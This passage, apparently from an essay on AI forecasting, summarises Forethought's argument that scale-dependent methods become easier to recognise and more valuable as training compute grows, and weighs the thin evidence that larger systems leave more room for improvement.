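Some people propose the opposite policy of letting compute grow while slowing research on methods. In the AI 2040 scenario, the largest runs would grow from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>32</sup> by 2035. Forethought doubts that anyone could hold back methods in those conditions, because a scale-dependent method's advantage becomes more obvious as budgets grow. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might still beat an LSTM by 100×, rather than 1,000×. Someone would still have to think of it, but recognising that it worked would take much less skill.

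Scale dependence can also raise the expected value of future ideas. In Forethought's account, each increase in compute makes new methods worth finding, so the gains from past methods are a weaker guide to the gains from the next ones. A method that would give a 3× gain today might give a 100× gain on a later compute budget. An intelligence explosion that began at 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP could draw on methods that would be useless at 10<sup>27</sup>. Someone who accepts this account might therefore think an explosion more likely after compute has grown further, even if they expect little from research on a fixed compute budget today.

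There is little evidence that later pools would be richer. Forethought points out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do much that no other primate's can, and that organising 10,000 people well probably gains more than organising ten. Both comparisons make it plausible that larger systems leave more room for improvement, but neither indicates how much more, or whether researchers would find the improvements quickly.
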